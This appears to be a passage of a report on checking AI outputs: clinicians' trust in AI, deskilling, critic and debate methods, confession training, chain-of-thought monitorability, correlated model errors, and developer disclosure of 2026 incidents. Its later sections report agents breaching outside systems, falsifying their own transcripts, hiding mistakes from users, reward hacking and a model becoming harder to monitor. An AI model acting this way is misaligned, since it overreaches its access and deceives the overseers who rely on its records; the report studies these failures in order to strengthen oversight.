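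The skin study shows the same pattern in a milder form. In 171 decisions the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, and in 61 of these the physician did not take the correct advice. The physicians could partly tell good advice from bad. They kept their own answer in 65 per cent of the disagreements where they were right and 36 per cent of those where the AI was right, so they were 1.8 times as likely to resist the AI when it was wrong. But because the AI was right in 171 of these 219 disagreements, they needed to be about 3.6 times as likely to do so just to match the accuracy of accepting every AI answer. Their final accuracy was 82.6 per cent, compared with the 87.5 per cent they would have reached by always accepting the AI's answer.

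Even seeing no supporting passage was not a good enough reason for physicians to reject the AI's answer. In disagreements of this kind where one side was right, the AI was right in 50 cases and the physician in 25.

In an earlier trial, access to a capable model barely improved physicians' scores. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model alongside their usual references. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians with ordinary references. Distrust may not be the only reason the physicians gained so little from the model, since they had to question it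 themselves and some may never have got its best answer.

An August 2026 article in Medical Economics reports that about 75 per cent of studies on the subject find *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who overrode a perfect AI in 15 per cent of cases, fit this pattern, as do the bail judges who lowered accuracy by overriding a risk score.

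On these figures, reviewers lose more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. But a physician who ignores correct advice does no worse than she would have without the AI, while one who adopts a wrong answer may harm a patient she would have treated correctly.

Whether the AI helps overall also depends on it staying accurate. Lung pathologists gave a wrong diagnosis in 78 per cent of readings where the AI was wrong and about 7 per cent where it was right. If those rates held as the AI got worse, the pathologists would do better without it once it was wrong in more than about 14 per cent of readings. They might catch more of the new errors if these fell in easier cases. But if they catch only a fifth of the errors, they are unlikely to notice the decline quickly, so the catch rate matters even while the AI is doing well.

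### Whether people lose the skill

The experiments so far measured how people respond to an AI while using it. Skill loss is a separate problem, and testing for it requires measuring how people perform once the AI is switched off. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators who only monitored an automated system would lose the ability to take over from it.

The best-known evidence from medicine is a Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. It covered four centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. Doctors then used the AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

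They measured the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The drop of six points has a margin of error of about four and a half points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

However, something other than AI could have caused it. All four centres adopted the AI at about the same time, and the study had no comparison centres without it. The number of examinations also rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more hurried, or the mix of patients may have changed. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not rule out other differences.

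Examinations with the AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the 28.4 per cent before its introduction. Such tools have generally raised detection in trials, so patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. Skill loss could still explain part of the fall, because a doctor whose own searching has deteriorated may do worse even with the tool. The detection rate can't settle this because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed. To find out, a second doctor would have to examine some of the same patients soon afterwards.

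Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive on days without the AI because they had grown used to its prompts. That would be just as bad for patients but easier to reverse. Researchers could tell which happened by withdrawing the AI for several months and measuring how quickly detection recovered.

Medical Economics calls the pattern "already documented" among endoscopists, which is too strong for one before-and-after comparison. *AutoAnalysis* offers a larger body of evidence, but its 1,955 results measure performance on a task, and it cautions that they do not establish what happens to skills over time. The Polish study is a good reason to measure skill wherever AI is introduced, but it is weak evidence of how much skill people lose.

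### A trial that could settle it

The lung project has most of what a decisive study would need, but splits it across separate studies. The pathologists' trial measured how people respond to the AI, but used cases that researchers had selected. Guo and colleagues also ran the AI on 1,357 consecutive patients at one hospital. That study gave natural error rates but measured only the AI's accuracy.

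A decisive trial would follow reviewers through a year or more of ordinary work with an unaltered AI. Hospitals could introduce it in randomly chosen departments first and in the others later, so that a change in caseload would affect both groups. Experts who had seen neither the AI's answer nor the reviewer's would establish the correct diagnosis in an audit sample, including cases where the AI and the reviewer agreed. Pathology suits this design because laboratories keep the slides. Occasional sessions without the AI would measure the reviewers' own skill.

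The main obstacle to measuring how many AI errors reviewers catch is the number of cases needed. Estimating the share caught to within five percentage points takes roughly 380 errors. If the AI is wrong in 2.3 per cent of cases, experts would have to check about 17,000 cases to find that many, and if it is wrong in one case in 1,000, about 380,000. A national screening programme or a benefits agency has enough cases, but a single hospital department does not.

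The results should give separate monthly counts of the AI errors reviewers caught and the correct answers they wrongly changed. If reviewers caught few errors and changed many correct answers throughout the year, that would be a strong argument for letting the AI decide routine cases. If they caught about a third of the errors at first and a smaller share as the year went on, that would support Bainbridge's account of monitoring and mean that the short experiments overstate how well reviewers perform.

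## Can a second AI check the first?

In the studies of real AI errors, doctors caught about a fifth to a third of them. Few institutions could afford to have people read everything their AI systems write. Home Office specialists checked only a small share of asylum summaries, but a second AI model could compare every summary with its transcript. Suppose that 1,500 of 10,000 summaries are faulty, and that the second model flags 80 per cent of the faulty ones and 10 per cent of the sound ones. Staff would then check the 2,050 flagged summaries, about a fifth of the total, and 1,200 of those would be faulty.

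A second model may miss the same errors as the first. If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors, 1 per cent get past both when their misses are independent, but 10 per cent do when they have the same blind spots. A third checker with those blind spots would not catch any more. In general, if the correlation between the two checkers' misses is *ρ*, the share of errors that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*, which is 5.5 per cent when *ρ* is 0.5.

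### Critics

A critic model reads another model's answer and writes down what is wrong with it, and a person or a third model then decides whether to accept the answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early critic that OpenAI built for computer code. The critic found more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and it found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic found about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports.

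*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps an AI judge assess answers from a stronger model. The stronger model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its answer. In some runs, a critic using the same model also said whether it agreed and why. The judge then ruled the answer right or wrong, and the researchers compared its rulings with the known solutions.

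The critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong model and judge. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement. The critic's help is encouraging because the critic was the same model that had produced the error, so a model can sometimes find its own mistakes when it checks an answer.

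In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the answer far less once it had the critic's opinion, much as students in the flight simulator watched the gauges less when they had an aid. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but Elasky and colleagues suggest a sensible test. Before relying on a critic, an institution should use cases with known answers to find out whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

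Critics also need the right information. *ExComm* (2026) gave its critic a reference solution, because without one it tended to misjudge work that depended on web searches. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system with separate critics for an AI's code and its charts. In 41 sessions, every critic approved work that the user then rejected, sometimes because the request hadn't said what the user meant. The paper treats this remaining error rate, about 7 per cent, as the practical limit of automated checking. The true rate may be higher, because counting rejections leaves out errors that users also missed.

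People can supply some of what AI critics lack. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed AI agents and a person through three sets of laboratory work. Agents often found faults by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether results made physical sense. The agents also corrected the person. When the person said no data had been collected yet, the lead agent pointed to the files on disk.

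### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than their judges. A judge who cannot find the flaw in a long argument may recognise it once an opponent points it out. If one model claims that an asylum seeker mentioned only one arrest, its opponent can quote the page that describes a second one.

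Early experiments gave mixed results. Debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but it helped less when the judge could see it too. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the debaters finding evidence rather than testing arguments.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Each participant chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. In a comparison condition, participants questioned a single AI adviser instead.

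| Who judged | What they had | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | A debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person | A single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Several people, by weighted vote | A debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | A debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate corrected false beliefs, but individual judges were still not much more accurate than a coin toss. The published percentages fit a group of 92 people whose right answers rose from 38 to 53, and random guessing would produce 53 or more about one time in eleven. The single adviser was also a weak comparison, because the researchers made it defend the false statement in half of the sessions. An adviser free to choose its answer would presumably have been right more often. The rise on related questions, from 51 to 58 per cent, could easily be chance, although Carro and colleagues say that the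 benefit carried over.

The AI judges gained less partly because they knew more to begin with. The fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy could be chance, and the model was still right more often than people were. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found AI judges more accurate than human judges, on disputed claims about COVID-19. After debates, AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges. An institution choosing a judge should therefore consider final accuracy as well as how much debate improves it.

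In panels of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer also switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did, even though the minority with the right answer had been more confident. In panels of different models, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often.

Debaters can win by persuading the judge without telling the truth. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had models work together instead. The models identified where they disagreed and examined the evidence on each point until they either agreed or isolated the claim their dispute depended on. Non-expert models judging the results were right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent for standard debate.

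Developers can also train a model through debate, rewarding it according to the judge's verdict. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that models trained this way are less likely to exploit flaws in their scoring than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. In other work that Carro and colleagues review, debaters trained against a weaker judge became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

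### Trained admission of faults

A third method is to ask the model that did the work to report any flaws in it. When training rewards a model only for answers that please raters, the model can score higher by hiding a flaw than by disclosing it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward disclosure separately from the answer.

The model first answers as usual and is then asked for a "confession", a report that lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A second reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for the admission.

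*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might cheat on a task but then confess honestly. Suppose an honest solution to a hard programming problem has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 per cent chance of fooling them. Training will favour the trick. A false confession might also fool its grader half the time, but an honest one can show how the trick worked, which is easy to verify. If the grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time, training will favour honest confessions over false ones.

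In one experiment, OpenAI asked a model for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences with those numbers whether or not they were right, and a weak grader accepted the labels. In its confession, the model reported that the counts were wrong. During training, the grader got worse at spotting failures in the letters, while the model eventually confessed to nearly all of them.

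Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 broke an instruction and did not admit it in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all responses, not just faulty ones, so the share of faults left unreported depends on how often the model misbehaved. That share would be about 9 per cent if the model misbehaved in half of its responses, and 44 per cent if it misbehaved in a tenth.

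Most of the unreported faults arose because the model was confused or hadn't detected its mistake. The blogger abhishuoza reproduced the method with a much smaller model and also found that honest confessions depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work. Confessions are therefore better suited to catching shortcuts than mistakes the model hasn't noticed. An agent that could not open a file and guessed its contents might well admit it. The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo might not have confessed if nothing in its processing marked the answer as doubtful.

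A confession can also be incomplete. In one of OpenAI's tests, models had a reason to give wrong answers on purpose. After confession training, they often admitted the wrong answers without giving the reason. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the faults it is asked about but leave out those nobody thought to ask about.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can read these steps for signs of trouble. In the letter experiment, the model wrote in its chain of thought that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate, but it presented the counts as exact in the letter. A caseworker who saw only the letter would have had to count the words to find this out.

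Written reasoning may still leave out what determined the answer. A model's internal calculations contain information that never appears in the text, and OpenAI's models could produce answers and honest confessions about them without any written reasoning. Researchers can look for omissions by changing one fact and running the case again. If a benefits system changes its decision when only the claimant's nationality changes, but its reasoning discusses only income, the reasoning left out a cause. In many of OpenAI's tests of this kind, an AI monitor did better with the model's reasoning than with its confession, though the confession helped in some.

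OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its new leading model GPT-6 Astra, said that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a reader of its written reasoning is less able to detect what the model is doing. Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model's system card, quoted by Gizmodo, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

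OpenAI based this finding largely on tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection, and it found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. So the finding doesn't show that Astra's reports are false more often. It does make a clean chain of thought weaker evidence that a report is true, although reasoning that reveals a fault is as useful as before. Suppose one report in ten is faulty and the reasoning reveals the fault 80 per cent of the time. About 2 per cent of the reports with clean reasoning will then be faulty. If the reasoning reveals only half of the faults, about 5 per cent will be.

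This evidence may become scarcer. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same internal layers repeatedly. Several safety experts were alarmed less by Astra than by the prospect of other developers extending the design until people could no longer read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. Barak and colleagues see confessions as a possible substitute because they don't depend on readable reasoning, but the method is at an early stage and OpenAI has tested it only on a small scale.

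### How often models fail together

All these methods work better if the checker's mistakes differ from those of the system it checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

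The 60 per cent figure applies only to cases where both models are wrong, so a second model would miss a smaller share of the first model's errors. Suppose the first model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and the second is also wrong in 40 of those 100. If they give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those 40 cases, 24 errors go unnoticed because the models agree. In the other 16, the models disagree, which at least gives someone a reason to look. If the models were equally accurate and their errors were independent, the second would be wrong in only 10 of the 100 cases and would give the same wrong answer as the first in about 3.

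Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones. The researchers recommend calibrating each combination of grader and graded model against ground truth.

Polling more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority did not always choose it. If 15 models were each right 75 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, their majority answer would be right about 98 per cent of the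 time.

Some shared errors arise because a question has one very tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models on ten sets of test questions. On their scale, 0 means that two models share wrong answers no more often than chance would predict, and 1 is the maximum. Pairs averaged roughly 0.14, which is above chance but far below the maximum.

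They also found a possible way to choose a better checker. They compressed pairs of models' answers to unrelated questions with file-compression software, which saves more space when two texts share patterns. Pairs whose answers had the least in common, after adjustment for which characters they used, scored 0.086 for shared failure, compared with 0.167 for pairs with the most in common. Differences in meaning between the answers showed no such trend. This is an association among 38 models, and nobody has shown that choosing checkers this way catches more errors.

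These studies had models answer test questions. Reviewing someone else's answer is a different task, and some critics have succeeded in finding their own model's mistakes, which suggests that the overlap may be smaller in reviewing. Human reviewers aren't fully independent of AI either, since the lung pathologists tended to fail on the same cases as their AI.

### Repetition mistaken for agreement

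Shared errors are especially dangerous when reports from different offices appear to confirm each other. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* relays a warning about this from a writer with experience of assessing intelligence. The CIA, the State Department, the military services and other US agencies will probably rely on the same base models, the general-purpose systems from which developers build specialised tools. Their assessments could all agree because one model misread the evidence, which the writer calls "synthetic consensus".

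Suppose a commander thinks a ship is as likely to be carrying weapons parts as not, and two agencies, each right 80 per cent of the time, report that it is. If their errors are independent, the probability rises to 94 per cent. If both reports repeat one model's conclusion, the probability is 80 per cent, the same as with one report, and the commander may launch an operation with more confidence than the reports justify.

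Agencies copied each other's mistakes long before AI, and their reports can still provide some confirmation when they use the same model. If two agencies give the model different intercepts, they have some protection against a bad intercept, but little against the model's tendency to misread a certain kind of manifest. The Chinese ship report passed through AI twice, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, but the second use was for formatting and did not test the claim. The writer summarised by Head Topics proposes having AI produce the strongest competing explanation instead. That could expose a weak inference, even one made by the same model, if officials checked the alternative against the evidence.

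### Testing for shared blind spots

Two checkers' results can't show whether their errors are independent. Suppose a set of files contains 100 errors and each checker finds 90. If their misses are independent, they both find the same 81, each finds 9 that the other misses, and both miss 1. If they miss the same 10, they never disagree. A manager who sees only the flags might prefer the second pair for its consistency, even though it misses 10 errors instead of 1.

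A proper test would run both checkers on real cases without showing either one the other's output. Experts would then examine a sample for errors, including cases both checkers had passed. If each checker missed 10 per cent of 1,000 errors, about 10 would get past both if their misses were independent, and 100 if they missed the same errors. A count of 10 would put the true share of errors missed by both at roughly 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. The researchers should also count each type of error separately, since two checkers could be nearly independent in missing wrong dates but both fail whenever a summary merges two arrests.

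Collecting 1,000 natural errors would take about 50,000 cases if the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of them. Planting errors takes less work, but researchers can plant only the kinds they think of, and a blind spot shared by several models may be one that nobody has thought of.

An institution can start by estimating how many errors remain after its AI checker has finished. In the asylum example, the checker would leave 7,950 summaries unflagged, 300 of them faulty. If specialists compared 400 randomly chosen unflagged summaries with their transcripts, they should find about 15 faulty ones, enough to put the remaining error rate at roughly 2 to 6 per cent. Whether that is low enough depends on what happens to the claimants whose summaries are faulty, and the rate may change whenever a developer updates either model.

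## Do AI developers disclose faults fully and in time?

An institution can check its own AI outputs, but it relies on developers to report faults that first appeared in training or at another customer. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how well this works. In several, AI agents that developers were training or testing entered or altered other organisations' computer systems. Nobody was using these agents to decide a claim or a diagnosis, but the incidents show how developers handled bad news that other people needed, and their dates are unusually well documented.

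### Five incidents and their dates

| Incident | Events began | Developer knew by | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | April | 30 July at the latest | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| Google's incident | May | September at the latest | Google confirmed it in September |
| OpenAI agents post on a German software wiki | 24 May | 21 June, apparently | Outside researchers published it on 4 September |
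| OpenAI model enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 12 August | The prime minister announced it on 24 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its agents on 21 July |

The delay between an incident and its publication includes the time a developer takes to notice the incident and the time it then takes to disclose it. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* mentions that the Anthropic breaches happened during testing. They became public three to four months after the first one, which could mean slow detection, slow disclosure or both. Google's delay could have the same causes.

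For the Medicare portal breach, the time OpenAI took to document the breach can be separated from the time it took to report it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The breach took place early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later, after searching billions of training and test runs. OpenAI then took 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

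OpenAI told the agency by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email a day and a half later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard on 19 September. When he announced the breach, Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also said that investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia might never have found out about the breach without OpenAI's review.

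The first notice was also wrong, or at least incomplete. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. Officials repeated this in a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September and described the breach as "low impact". Ten days later OpenAI contradicted its earlier assurance in a fuller statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have discovered this only after sending the email.

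Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI went public the next day, which is hard to fault. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had earlier missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

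The wiki incident is the most awkward for OpenAI, because outside researchers found it and the company had not disclosed it. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A moderator started deleting them in June. On 21 June, someone browsed the site from OpenAI's office network, and the posts stopped the next day. The timing suggests that staff knew of the incident about 75 days before the researchers published it, though it doesn't prove who knew what.

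OpenAI said it had treated the wiki posts as a research finding, another case of *misalignment*, or AI behaviour that departs from what people intended. It put research findings in papers and system cards, but it handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, through a process that includes notifying people. Whether anyone outside OpenAI heard about an incident therefore depended on how the company classified it. A wiki moderator cannot learn from a paper on the general tendencies of agents that the posts he is deleting came from OpenAI.

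### A voluntary timetable

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new procedure for reporting them. Employees can flag a suspected incident for review. The company then aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties.

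That exception covers the cases where delay matters most to outsiders. The Medicare breach, which involved a third party, was not among the six, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days before. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August. An official in the minister's office read about the new deadlines and asked whether they applied to the breach.

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates when OpenAI discovered some of the six. It found several on 25 May, 114 days before publication, and another on 9 July, 69 days before. The July finding bears directly on AI-written reports. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI saw many copies of the model write instructions into their own working summaries to hide mistakes from the user and, in some cases, to invent missing historical data. The released model may not do this, but an agency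 choosing a model to draft its reports would have wanted to know sooner.

OpenAI admits that its earlier disclosures were ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. Its new criteria, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), give priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge safety assumptions. These criteria are sensible for researchers but leave a gap for customers, to whom a familiar fault that happens every day may matter more than a strange one that happened once. A collection of novel cases also can't show how often faults occur.

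### What outsiders added on Hugging Face

OpenAI invited three people to investigate the Hugging Face breach: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose views on deference appeared earlier. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices.

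Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, not to steal the answers. They also found that agents had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, with small and obvious falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. This matters for every later investigation because transcripts are the main evidence of what an agent did.

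OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for known steps of the intrusion. This method favours agents whose role is already understood. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, which partly overlapped with the first set. The investigators then traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors and estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the main message board.

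The investigators had far too much material to read. A single transcript could run to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so they handed most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The copies wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had to defer to them "to a substantial extent". One copy missed a large amount of data in an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively.

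About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol, so the best outside investigation of an AI incident so far relied on an AI reader that might share blind spots, or sympathies, with the agents under investigation. Wijk and colleagues say that people could not have done the work in the time available. They did not catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. Findings based on counts and traced messages are therefore more reliable than the anecdotes about what agents were thinking, many of which Sol selected and summarised.

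OpenAI set the dates and agreed the seven questions, which excluded whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had handled the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) maintains that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe, which is the claim that most concerns its customers. Wijk and colleagues think such safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this because it was out of scope.

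OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no fee, but they admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. This is a good reason not to rely on invitations. METR's own list of what investigators need, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, includes running every model involved and searching its training data. The investigators could do neither, because OpenAI had locked away the main model and the training was out of scope.

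A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The board can investigate an air crash without the airline's invitation, and the airline can't edit the board's conclusions.

### System cards and transparency scores

Most of what developers publish about faults is routine reporting. The system cards that accompany new models describe tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and give rates of false answers, deception or refusal. They often summarise work by outside testers too. The cards are valuable, but the developer usually chooses the tests, the conditions and the results to publish. A caseworkers' union that wanted to know how often a model omits facts from a 50-page transcript would depend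 on the developer having thought to test for it.

Cards also come too late, because developers publish them at release and the worst behaviour of 2026 occurred before release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. The model that entered the Medicare portal was also internal. Such models have no product launch at which the developer would publish a card.

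The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on whether they disclose 100 pieces of information, from training data to the effects of their models on society. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 points, down from 58 the year before, partly because the researchers had made the criteria more demanding. IBM led with 95. Among the best-known developers, Anthropic had 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

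These scores measure whether a company publishes a type of information, not whether the information is accurate or how soon it came out. IBM's score of 95 is no evidence that it would report an incident faster than OpenAI, and a company could raise its score considerably by describing its training data while saying nothing about a breach.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most heavily trained models to report a "critical safety incident". The law defines four kinds:

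- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

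New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely but sets a shorter deadline. The EU has two sets of duties, one for general-purpose models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" and one for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring or benefits. Under EU law, a *serious incident* involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

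| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
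| EU, models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The national market surveillance authority | Set by each member state |

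The Medicare breach probably would not have triggered the California duty. Nobody died, the known damage was far below $1 billion, and the public accounts don't describe the model deceiving OpenAI. If it had triggered the duty, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. The Hugging Face attack is less clear because the agents tried to falsify their own records, and lawyers could dispute whether that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. EU law may not have applied to either incident, because the AI Act exempts research and testing of a model before it reaches the market.

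Most ordinary faults fall even further outside the American laws. A model that left the second arrest out of thousands of asylum summaries would do a lot of harm without coming close to meeting any of California's four definitions. The EU's high-risk duties fit such a fault much better, because wrongful decisions can breach fundamental rights. But the EU has postponed its main high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. Someone would also have to connect the wrongful decisions to the summaries before the deadline started to run.

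Reports under California's SB 53 go to the state, and the law does not require a developer to tell the organisation that its model harmed. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but with the details anonymised and combined. EU authorities must also protect trade secrets and other confidential material. A hospital that uses the model may therefore learn nothing about a fault, even if the developer has obeyed the law. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries cover unreleased models, but they are confidential too.

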